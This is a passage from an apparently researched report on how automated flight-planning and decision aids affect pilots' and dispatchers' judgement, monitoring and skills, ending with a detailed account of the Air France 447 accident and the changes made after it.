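The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers and reported the results separately in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both experiments in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that a computer's recommendation can significantly affect a person's decision if it appears early in that person's own evaluation of the problem. The recommendations influenced how people assessed the situation as well as how they compared the alternatives.

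This matters for tools such as Dynamic Weather Routes, whose alerts may be what first prompts staff to think about a flight. The dispatcher study also makes it less likely that the influence was limited to pilots. However, it used the same software and design with different people, so it could not show whether other storms or better displays would produce the same result.

Philip Smith, who led the project, continued to study brittle software for decades. His list of selected publications, *Personal favorites from our work at OSU*, includes work on software for identifying antibodies in blood, a 2018 book chapter on making brittle technologies useful, and a 2020 paper with Baumann on automation's unintended effects on its users. None of the titles appears to refer to a larger repeat of the storm experiment with pilots. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a study of 32 pilots that examined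 the related idea of supporting pilots' reasoning continuously instead of only giving them an answer.

### Minutes saved and bad routes accepted

The usual safeguard against brittle software is to keep a person "in the loop", so that someone with experience makes the final decision. Smith and McCoy argued that this principle alone is of little use to designers. Designers may overlook a situation, misjudge how the software will respond to it, or lack the technology to handle it. But pilots and dispatchers also make mistakes, and giving them more of the work creates more chances for error. A person made the final decision in all three versions of the test bed, and in each version at least one person chose the route between the severe cells.

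In Case 2, four of the ten sketching pilots lost eight minutes each, an average of 3.2 minutes across the group, while the automatic group lost none. In Case 3, the automatic version led to three more poor choices per ten pilots than the sketching version. These results allow a rough comparison. If an airline had 100 flights like Case 2 for every flight like Case 3, and the experiment's rates held, the automatic version would save 320 minutes for every 0.3 additional poor choices, or almost 18 hours of flying per additional poor choice.

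These rates are too uncertain to use in a real decision, but they show why a tool's overall record can be misleading. The benefits are common and easy to measure, while bad suggestions may be rare and many crews who accept one will come to no harm. An airline that looked only at time and fuel would see an improvement with the automatic version even if more of its crews were flying between severe storms.

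The airline might be able to avoid the harm and still keep the savings. The software could calculate routes after the pilot has looked at the storm, or check a route that the pilot has drawn. Layton and colleagues also suggested having the flight crew review a dispatcher's proposed routes, or having a dispatcher review the crew's. The dispatcher experiment suggests that, for this to work well, the second person should study the weather before seeing the first person's route.

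The pilots liked the test bed. One said using it was "like delegating responsibility", although a captain would still be responsible for the route.

### What planning software can do in 2026

Layton and colleagues concluded that fully automating en-route planning would remain infeasible "for the foreseeable future". They argued that computers could not adequately reason about complex, uncertain events or weigh safety against cost and passenger comfort.

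Software can now do some of both. The route planner from 2018 allowed for uncertainty in how storms develop, and a program can weigh risk against fuel once someone has decided how much extra fuel a given reduction in risk is worth. Faster software cannot make that decision. IATA, the airlines' trade association, notes in its white paper *Flight planning in the digital age* (2024) that when conditions change in flight, only the airline may be able to identify a better path, because which path is better depends on that airline's own mix of objectives.

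Most products that airlines use still leave the choice to a dispatcher. Aircraft IT (2025) describes how the Flightkeys planning system accounts for both an airline's own restrictions and those that authorities publish. Jeppesen's *Stop Letting Repetitive Work Drive Up Your Dispatch Labor Costs* promotes software that monitors flights before departure and alerts dispatchers only when something significant changes, such as the weather. These alerts resemble the ones Layton and colleagues proposed, which would also have warned about the computer's own suggestions.

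Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from the routing software Flyways AI during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, according to Aerospace America. This is far below the nine out of ten in Case 1, but the two figures are hard to compare because Flyways proposed improvements to routes that were often already acceptable, while the pilots in the experiment had to find a way around a storm.

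One recent product comes close to following the researchers' advice to show several routes. In May 2026, the cargo airline Kalitta Air and the software company Skywise described a new version of Skywise's flight-planning program. According to Kalitta Air's *Transforming Flight Planning* (2026), dispatchers used to compare routes using estimates, but the program now calculates several complete routes at once. Skywise (2026) quotes a Kalitta manager who says the resulting table helps answer questions about cost, crew time and whether each route is valid. Skywise also reports that, in preliminary data, flights arrived up to 41 minutes faster.

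A table like this makes it harder to overlook an efficient route, the sketching pilots' main problem in Case 2. It might not have helped in Case 3, where the eastern route looked better on the measures the pilots compared.

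## Experiments on whether people can still check the machine

The pilots in the 1994 experiment used unfamiliar software for four short cases, one of which the researchers had chosen to expose a flaw in the software. Airline crews, by contrast, may use the same system for years and hardly ever see it fail, which affects how closely they watch it, what they practise, and how much they know about the situation when they have to step in.

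### The hardest work and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as possible, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators are left with the rest, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

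Taking over from an automated process requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching the process may be inexperienced again by the time it fails. Something has usually gone wrong when the operator has to take over, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people build it by acting and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would never have the chance to acquire.

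People also need to know the current state of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. The crew in the worked example have about ten minutes to decide what to do about the storm. If they have been following it on radar, they already know much of what they need, but if they first learn of it from an alert, they also have to catch up in that time.

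Bainbridge considered monitoring close to impossible, although it seems easier than taking over. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making people write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since they can record numbers without taking them in.

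If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. A person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, even though the computer may have been installed because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge proposed that the computer should decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient, a condition that an algorithm scoring hundreds of routes a minute does not meet.

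Bainbridge relied on reasoning and other people's research rather than a new experiment. Many of the problems Bainbridge described persisted, and *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a reassessment of the same title, was still proposing research on them 34 years later.

### Noticing that the automation has failed

People may stop watching automation that behaves consistently, a lapse that researchers call complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with 40 people, who used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the system detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high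 every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system had missed.

When monitoring was their only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. Boredom therefore cannot fully explain the result, although Bainbridge's point about vigilance might suggest that it does. When people had several tasks, they seem to have moved their attention to the ones that needed it and away from the one the automation appeared to be handling. That is usually a sensible way to manage a heavy workload. A crew near a storm, with radio calls to make and radar to interpret, has the same reason to do it.

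The sessions totaled only two hours per person, so the experiment cannot establish how monitoring changes over years of use. Spotting mistakes was also probably easier in the laboratory than in real life, where they can be much rarer. If a routing tool makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 recommendations and a pilot sees 250 recommendations a year, the pilot will meet such a mistake about once every four years and will have little idea of what one looks like. Making the tool fail more often might keep people alert, but, as Bainbridge pointed out, they would then stop trusting it.

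Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. They looked for errors of omission, in which a pilot misses a problem because the automation gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a pilot acts on an automated cue that is wrong. Near a storm, a pilot would make an error of omission by missing a growing cell that the software has not marked, and an error of commission by climbing to a recommended altitude that the radar shows to be unsafe.

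Mosier and colleagues varied how far the pilots would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other evidence and made fewer errors. This finding came from an analysis after the experiment, so it may only mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in software for selecting job applicants, cites other flight-simulation research in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy did reduce the bias.

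The law already makes the captain responsible for decisions on board. If instructions from researchers do not reliably make pilots check the automation, legal responsibility may not either, especially on routine flights, when they do not expect to have to explain their decisions.

The pilots also "remembered" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. An airline that asks its crews whether they checked a recommendation against the radar may therefore get answers that are sincere but wrong.

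People with no flying experience make similar errors. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied only on the flight instruments. Students are a poor substitute for airline pilots, but the experiment included a group doing the same task without the aid, which many studies of pilots lack.

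### Advice about ice, right and wrong

Icing is a good test of how pilots use advice, because they often cannot see where the ice is, and the correct way to recover from a stall depends on its location. The wrong recovery makes the stall worse. If ice makes the wing stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If it makes the tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back, usually while retracting the flaps.

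*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a system that would measure how ice was affecting an aircraft and inform the crew. The researchers first sent 6,407 questionnaires to regional airline pilots and received 386 replies, so those who replied may not be typical. Of these, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, although pilots cannot always see the tailplane. Autopilots can make icing even harder to notice, because they compensate for its effects on the controls. In the team's simulations, an autopilot set to hold altitude in severe icing could keep doing so until the aircraft stalled.

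Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two ways of presenting the system's information. Of the 27 pilots, nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display with instructions on what to do. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking that icing causes in the airframe or the controls, so pilots had some evidence to check the display against. The displays were right 70% of the time.

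Without an aid, the stall rate was 30%. It fell to 18% when the aid was right, but rose to 89% when the aid was wrong. At those rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to more stalls than no aid at all:

0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% ≈ 39%

The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well with it as without it. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability. The last column shows what would happen if pilots recognised every wrong message and then flew as if they had no aid.

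| How often the aid is right | Stall rate if pilots respond as they did in the experiment | Stall rate if they recognise every wrong message |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 39% | 22% |
| 83% | 30% | 20% |
| 90% | 25% | 19% |
| 99% | 19% | 18% |

These figures are only illustrative. Bragg and colleagues do not say how many approaches each percentage is based on, and pilots would probably trust an aid more if it were right more often. But even if every wrong message from the 99% aid caused a stall, the overall rate would still be about 19%. The overall rate therefore may not show whether crews can still catch the aid's mistakes.

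The stall rates combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information was especially harmful when it came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A likely reason for the harm from commands is that a pilot can follow one without working out what to do. A pilot who reads "tailplane ice" still has to work that out, and may notice that the shaking does not fit.

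The status display is at the "inform" level of the authority ladder and the command display is at the "recommend" level, so a rule limiting software to advice would allow either.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, however, suggested that even a command that is sometimes wrong may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall. They suggested that a status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A crew with ten minutes to get past a storm has time to interpret information, so this advice favours a status display.

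### Taking over

A person who notices a failure still has to understand the situation well enough to act. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness, and it includes knowing what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge. They varied how much control people had over the decisions, then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended strongly on their level of control.

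Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who are given a decision can read the information behind it without working out what each piece means for the decision, which they would have to do if they were making it themselves. This explanation and the 1999 simulation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* suggest that making decisions and carrying them out both help to keep people ready.

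Automation can also give people more time to think. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot planned more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. They planned less deeply in abnormal weather, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the conditions. An autopilot that holds the aircraft steady may help a crew plan a route around a storm, but software that plans the route could leave them less prepared to do it themselves.

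### Which flying skills fade

A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found that pilots forget some skills faster than others. It trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, tracking the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

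Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the same pattern applied to them. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator for about five hours. Another pilot sat beside them and carried out tasks on request, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

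The researchers tested the pilots' handling by having them fly with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and by hand without one. The automatic throttle was off only when pilots flew without the flight director.

| Measure | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed wrong by more than 10 knots while arriving | 8% | 23% | 15% |
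| Altitude wrong by more than 300 feet while arriving | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Speed wrong by more than 10 knots after abandoning a landing | Not tested | 38% | 6% |
| Time spent thinking about unrelated matters | 20.0% | 11.7% | 6.9% |

The first three rows give the share of assigned speeds or altitudes that pilots missed. Casner and colleagues concluded that handling skills were mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The differences during arrival were not statistically significant, but 16 pilots are too few to rule out a real difference. After an abandoned landing, pilots controlled their speed much better with less automation. The arrival results led the researchers to suspect that the automatic throttle, or pilots' understanding of it, causes problems when the autopilot is off. Partial automation may therefore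 be harder to manage than full automation or none.

Pilots had more trouble with tasks that required thought. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate with radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Almost all of them could tune and reach a beacon, but they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Errors that large suggest the pilots had lost track of the plan, because clumsy handling would rarely take an aircraft so far from its altitude.

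The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and introduced three faults: a wrong heading, a wrong altitude, and a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong. The Air France 447 accident in 2009 also began with faulty airspeed readings. Pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigating and recognizing failures than with handling the aircraft. Those whose thoughts wandered more when using automation tended to do worse at navigating and recognizing failures.

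That last result fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does, but it is only a correlation, and pilots who understand navigation less well might find it harder to stay interested. Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so they could not measure how much anyone's skills had declined. A real copilot would also have helped catch some of the errors.

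Other studies are less reassuring about manual flying skills. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

The studies may agree more than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in practice, such as a speed wrong by more than 10 knots, while *Flying the Needles* measured average deviations from the ideal path. Pilots can become less precise and still stay within Casner's limits. However, Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres without automation and found performance below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, although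 the pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill.

When a crew is avoiding a storm, the loss of thinking skills is probably a greater concern than the loss of hand-flying skills. A crew that rejects a recommended route usually still has an autopilot to fly the aircraft, but has to estimate distances, fuel and the storm's movement to find another route. If severe turbulence or a fault disconnects the autopilot, the crew will have to make those estimates while flying by hand.

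### The line between analysis and advice

Most of these experiments involved few people, and their tasks differed widely. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) therefore combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. It compared systems by their "degree of automation", which is higher if a system takes over a later stage of a task or does more of the work within a stage. A program that chooses an altitude has a higher degree of automation than one that only predicts the storm top.

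With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while the system worked. But when it failed, they performed worse, and they were less aware of the situation. These problems were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

On the authority ladder, that line lies between informing and recommending. Software starts recommending before it has any authority to act, and a rule requiring a pilot's consent applies only after that point. The icing experiment found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information.

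The pattern is less clear in individual studies. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had examined the degree of automation systematically and that their results were somewhat mixed. It also describes a common assumption that a medium degree is the best compromise because it provides some of the benefits while keeping people involved. However, a medium degree may not be best if the drawbacks increase sharply at one point on the scale.

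David Kaber, whose essay opened the debate over levels of automation, was concerned that individual experiments showed inconsistent trends. Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that experimental data cannot practically be used to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. They would rather derive design principles from observing such systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off and argued that simplifying and elaborating the model could answer some of Kaber's concerns. The trade-off remains influential, and Johnson (2025) describes it as clear.

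Jamieson and Skraaning's objection is a strong one in airline operations. An experiment with one person and one computer would not have shown, for example, that US dispatchers would know less about congestion once they no longer needed permission for their routes. Designers can still take the meta-analysis as a warning that recommendations need more testing than displays of information, though they cannot use it to predict how large the harm will be. They can then test the actual tool with crews, dispatchers and controllers working together.

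### Do the usual remedies work?

Some evidence supports training. *Check the box!* cites a flight-simulation study in which people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Crews in the same study were as prone to the bias as people working alone. It is less certain that the effect of a warning would last through years of correct recommendations. Pilots also need independent information to verify the system against.

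Bainbridge pointed out that training for failures is limited because instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen. She recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, and found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply intelligence. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice during ordinary work.

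Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. An airline that tells its pilots to verify everything could lose the benefit of the software, or its pilots could quietly stop verifying when they are busy.

Explanations let people see what a system is doing and why. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but found no such benefit from displaying the system's confidence. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that most research on transparency, reliability and task difficulty has used aids that diagnose a situation. There is less evidence on aids that recommend an action, where the meta-analysis found the drawbacks most likely. Bainbridge also raised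 the doubt that a display that is very easy to understand might teach people less about the system, because they remember information better if they have to think about its meaning.

**Showing pilots the aid's confidence** did help in a later icing experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared two groups of 15 instructor pilots, each of whom flew 28 approaches. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence in its current assessment. The pilots with the updates stalled significantly less often and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it did not work.

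The two results on confidence may conflict because the tasks differed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that people's biases in interpreting probabilities vary with the task. In the icing experiment, pilots could feel within moments whether their response was working, and a low confidence figure gave them a reason to try the opposite one. A crew that climbs over a storm gets no such quick feedback, and may not find out that the forecast was wrong until it is too late to go around. A confidence figure can also mislead if the model behind it is wrong, since a program that had missed a growing cell could display high confidence in a dangerous route.

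People may also find it hard to adjust to changing reliability without help. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, volunteers sorted shapes with automated cues. The cues' reliability affected performance less when the researchers randomly mixed cues of different reliability than when each level had its own block of trials. Sorting shapes is very different from flying, but the result suggests one reason an overall reliability figure may be of little use to a crew deciding about one storm.

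**Regular manual work** is the remedy that follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. She suggested that operators take control for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. *Flying the Needles* supports this for manual flying, because recent practice best predicted accuracy. It recommends suitable training for long-haul crews, or letting them fly some short-haul routes. But switching off the autopilot does not exercise every skill. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, and none practised navigating without the computer.

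Practice for storms should therefore include planning. A crew could occasionally work out a route or altitude from the radar and the forecast before looking at the software's suggestion, and then compare the two. On a quiet flight this would add little work, and the crew would learn where the software tends to differ from their own judgement. No experiment described here has tested whether this would preserve their planning skill.

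Airlines cannot rely on pilots to ask for practice when they need it. The pilots in Gillen's study overestimated their skills, and *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* raises the possibility that people who work with AI lose skills without realising it. Airlines already test how well their pilots fly, but to detect a decline in planning, they would also have to give crews a storm scenario without an automated recommendation and see what route they choose.

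## Air France 447: a storm crossing and a sudden return of control

Unlike the pilots in Casner's experiment, who knew that researchers were testing them, the crew of Air France 447 had no warning before they lost their airspeed readings and autopilot. It happened at night on 1 June 2009, as they crossed a belt of storms over the Atlantic. Their Airbus A330, bound from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents. It draws on flight recorders recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

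### The decision about the storms

The route crossed the intertropical convergence zone, a band near the equator where clusters of thunderstorms are common. The crew's forecast charts showed areas of storms with tops up to FL450, but not the positions of individual storms. At 0:31 UTC, the airline's dispatch office messaged the crew that satellite images showed storm activity on the route ahead, but did not recommend a detour. Satellite images from that night show a cluster of powerful storms, about 400 km from east to west, over the planned path.

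The aircraft was at FL350, with the captain and a copilot at the controls. The copilot, who was flying, repeatedly raised the idea of climbing out of the cloud layer. The flight management computer calculated a recommended maximum level from factors such as weight and air temperature. The air was about 11°C warmer than standard, which lowered this limit to between FL372 and FL376, according to a later simulation. FL370 was just within the limit, but Air France crews customarily stayed some distance below it, which BEA considers the likely reason this crew ruled FL370 out. The copilot also considered FL360, a non-standard level for an eastbound flight. The captain was reluctant, apparently because they would have less room to manoeuvre if the turbulence continued there.

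At about 2:02, the captain left to rest without giving instructions for crossing the storms. A second, more experienced copilot had taken the left seat as the monitoring pilot, who handles the radio and systems and checks the flight path. At about 2:08, he noticed that the radar was at its standard sensitivity and turned it up to maximum. He also suggested going left, and the crew turned about 12 degrees. BEA's analysis suggests that the new radar image prompted the turn, although its chronology lists the turn first. When the autopilot disconnected two minutes later, the turn had moved the aircraft only about 3 nautical miles sideways.

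Other crews that night made larger detours.

| Flight | When it passed | Level | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LH507 | About 20 minutes earlier | FL350 | About 10 nautical miles west |
| IB6024 | About 12 minutes later | FL370 | About 30 nautical miles east |
| AF459 | About 37 minutes later | FL350, then FL370 | 20 nautical miles west, then 70 to 80 east |

The crew of IB6024 went around the storms even at FL370, so Air France 447 would probably still have needed a detour if it had climbed to that level. AF459's captain had already turned his radar up to maximum after flying through turbulence that it had not shown. A line of storms appeared yellow and red at that setting, but only green and yellow at the standard one. The Air France 447 crew may therefore have spent much of their approach looking at a radar picture that understated the storms.

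It is hard to say the crew chose badly. The recorders did not store the radar image, and BEA thinks it was probably not alarming. Some other crews turned away only after meeting moderate or severe turbulence, whereas Air France 447 met only light turbulence. Nobody on the ground helped with the decision to turn. The crew had last spoken to a controller at 1:35, and three attempts to set up a data link with the next control centre, in Dakar, failed because Dakar's system lacked a complete flight plan.

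The pilots discussed turbulence, but not the danger that ice crystals could block their speed sensors. Air France crews had reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and similar A340s between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline had sent pilots a note about the problem. The crews had kept control each time, and in autumn 2008 Air France judged that the problem posed no immediate threat to safety.

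### From the autopilot's disconnection to the stall

An A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow. Ice crystals entered the probes faster than the heaters could melt them, and the measured speeds fell. The computers that run the autopilot and the flight controls compare the three speeds and reject values that disagree too much. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected, followed within seconds by the automatic thrust. The flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections. In alternate law, the computers warn a pilot who is about to stall the aircraft but no longer override the pilot's inputs to prevent the stall.

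| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left display shows the correct speed again, about 50 knots lower than before |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls up |
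| Shortly after 2:11 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet, falling at some 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right as the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying moved the stick from side to side to level the wings. He also pulled it back. At high altitude, an aircraft has little spare thrust, so it can climb steeply only by losing speed. This one climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and slowed until the wing could no longer support it. In a simulation with no pilot input, the aircraft slowly rolled, but its pitch and altitude barely changed.

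The crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning, compared with about ten minutes in the worked example. The BEA judges that it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned.

### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. Small vanes measure this angle, but they are unreliable in weak airflow. To prevent false alarms, the designers made the system ignore the vanes if all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. They had not allowed for a stall so deep that the measured speeds would fall that low in flight.

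At about 2:11:45, the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees, the measured speeds dropped below the limit at which the system accepted angle readings, and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speeds rose, the system accepted the readings again and the warning resumed. At least twice he then pulled back, and the warning stopped. Pulling back therefore seemed like a better response than lowering the nose. The warning restarted ten times before the end of the flight.

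Blocked probes had also cut short the first stall warnings. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on speed, so when all three speeds read far too low, the threshold rose to about 10 degrees and the warning stopped several seconds early. The crew heard only fragments, which were easier to dismiss as false.

The flight director was also misleading, because its steering bars directed the pilots to raise the nose when they needed to lower it. The bars disappeared when the measured airspeeds disagreed and came back automatically when two of the airspeeds matched. Before the failure, the bars had guided the aircraft to hold its altitude, but they returned in a mode that held a rate of climb. At 2:10:26, the target was 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the aircraft had just been climbing. From 2:10:47, just before the long stall warning, until 2:11:40, the target was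 a climb of 1,400 feet per minute.

The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the flight director bars. A NASA case study (2012) points out that thousands of hours of flying had reinforced this habit. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) goes further in its headline than the evidence does. The recorder did not store the position of the bars, so investigators had to reconstruct it. The pilot's stick movements are consistent with following the bars, but he had begun pulling up before they showed any climb.

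### Skill, feedback and teamwork

The case for poor flying skill begins with the stick inputs, which BEA calls abrupt and excessive. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so pilots almost never fly by hand at that height. Neither copilot had received high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Air France's simulator training had covered the procedure just after take-off, without alarms, and the copilots had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude. "Lost skill" is therefore only partly accurate, because they had never learned to fly by hand at cruising height. Basic training had taught them to lower the nose in a stall, but they did not recognise that they were in one.

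An earlier flight suggests that the initial pull-up was not unique to this crew. In 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled up when their autopilot disconnected after ice blocked at least two probes. They pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. It is harder to explain why the pilot flying Air France 447 kept pulling. BEA ruled out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty. Among the several possibilities it offers is that, under stress, he was more or less consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted to make before the failure.

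The evidence is stronger that confusing feedback would have troubled other crews too. The computers had detected that the speeds were wrong, but the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. No instrument showed the angle of attack. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and the stall's buffeting could be mistaken for a sign of excessive speed.

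BEA studied 13 other cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and A340s. None of the recorded data or crew accounts showed that the pilots had applied the procedure, and in nine cases a stall warning sounded. In a wider set of 17 events, many crews considered the warning inconsistent with their situation. But in the 13 cases the aircraft stayed within safe limits, and their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents. Bad feedback can therefore explain why a crew misunderstood the failure, but it does not by itself explain why the crew of Air France 447 climbed 3,000 feet. The comparison includes only flights that ended safely, so it cannot show how often such a failure would lead to a crash.

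Coordination broke down mostly after the failure. At first the copilots divided the work sensibly, with one flying and the other trying to identify the fault. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but he gave no target altitude or nose angle. When the nose came down somewhat, he went back to diagnosing the fault. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to do, and the two side-sticks do not move together, so one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing. Later, the monitoring pilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so.

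The captain had also implicitly made the less experienced copilot his replacement. That copilot had 807 hours on the aircraft type, compared with the other's 4,479. During the emergency, leadership passed informally to his more experienced colleague. Neither had received specific training for flying together without a captain. However, BEA found no particular fault in the handover that the captain could have corrected to change the outcome.

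The three problems made each other worse. The pilot's inputs created a second emergency while the messages kept his colleague busy with the first. Better teamwork might have stopped the climb even if neither pilot understood the failure. Of the three problems, the sustained pull on the stick is the clearest difference between this flight and those that recovered.

### What changed afterwards

Air France had already decided to replace the probes. The first new ones arrived six days before the accident, but this aircraft still had the old model. The airline finished replacing that model across its A330s and A340s by 11 June 2009. The European regulator, EASA, then banned the old model on both types and allowed only one of each aircraft's three probes to be the replacement model. Air France fitted Goodrich probes in the other two positions. EASA also proposed certification standards that covered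 ice crystals, which the existing tests had not adequately represented.

In summer 2009, Air France added a simulator session covering unreliable airspeed in cruise, high-altitude flying in alternate law, and approaches to a stall. From March 2010, the captain had to name a relief pilot, who would sit on the left and monitor while the other copilot flew. In December 2010, EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent with the flight for 30 seconds.

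BEA also recommended that EASA review the automatic return of the flight director and the loss of the stall warning at very low speeds, and study a dedicated warning to help crews understand such a failure. It recommended that EASA and the FAA consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, and that EASA make surprise part of pilots' training.

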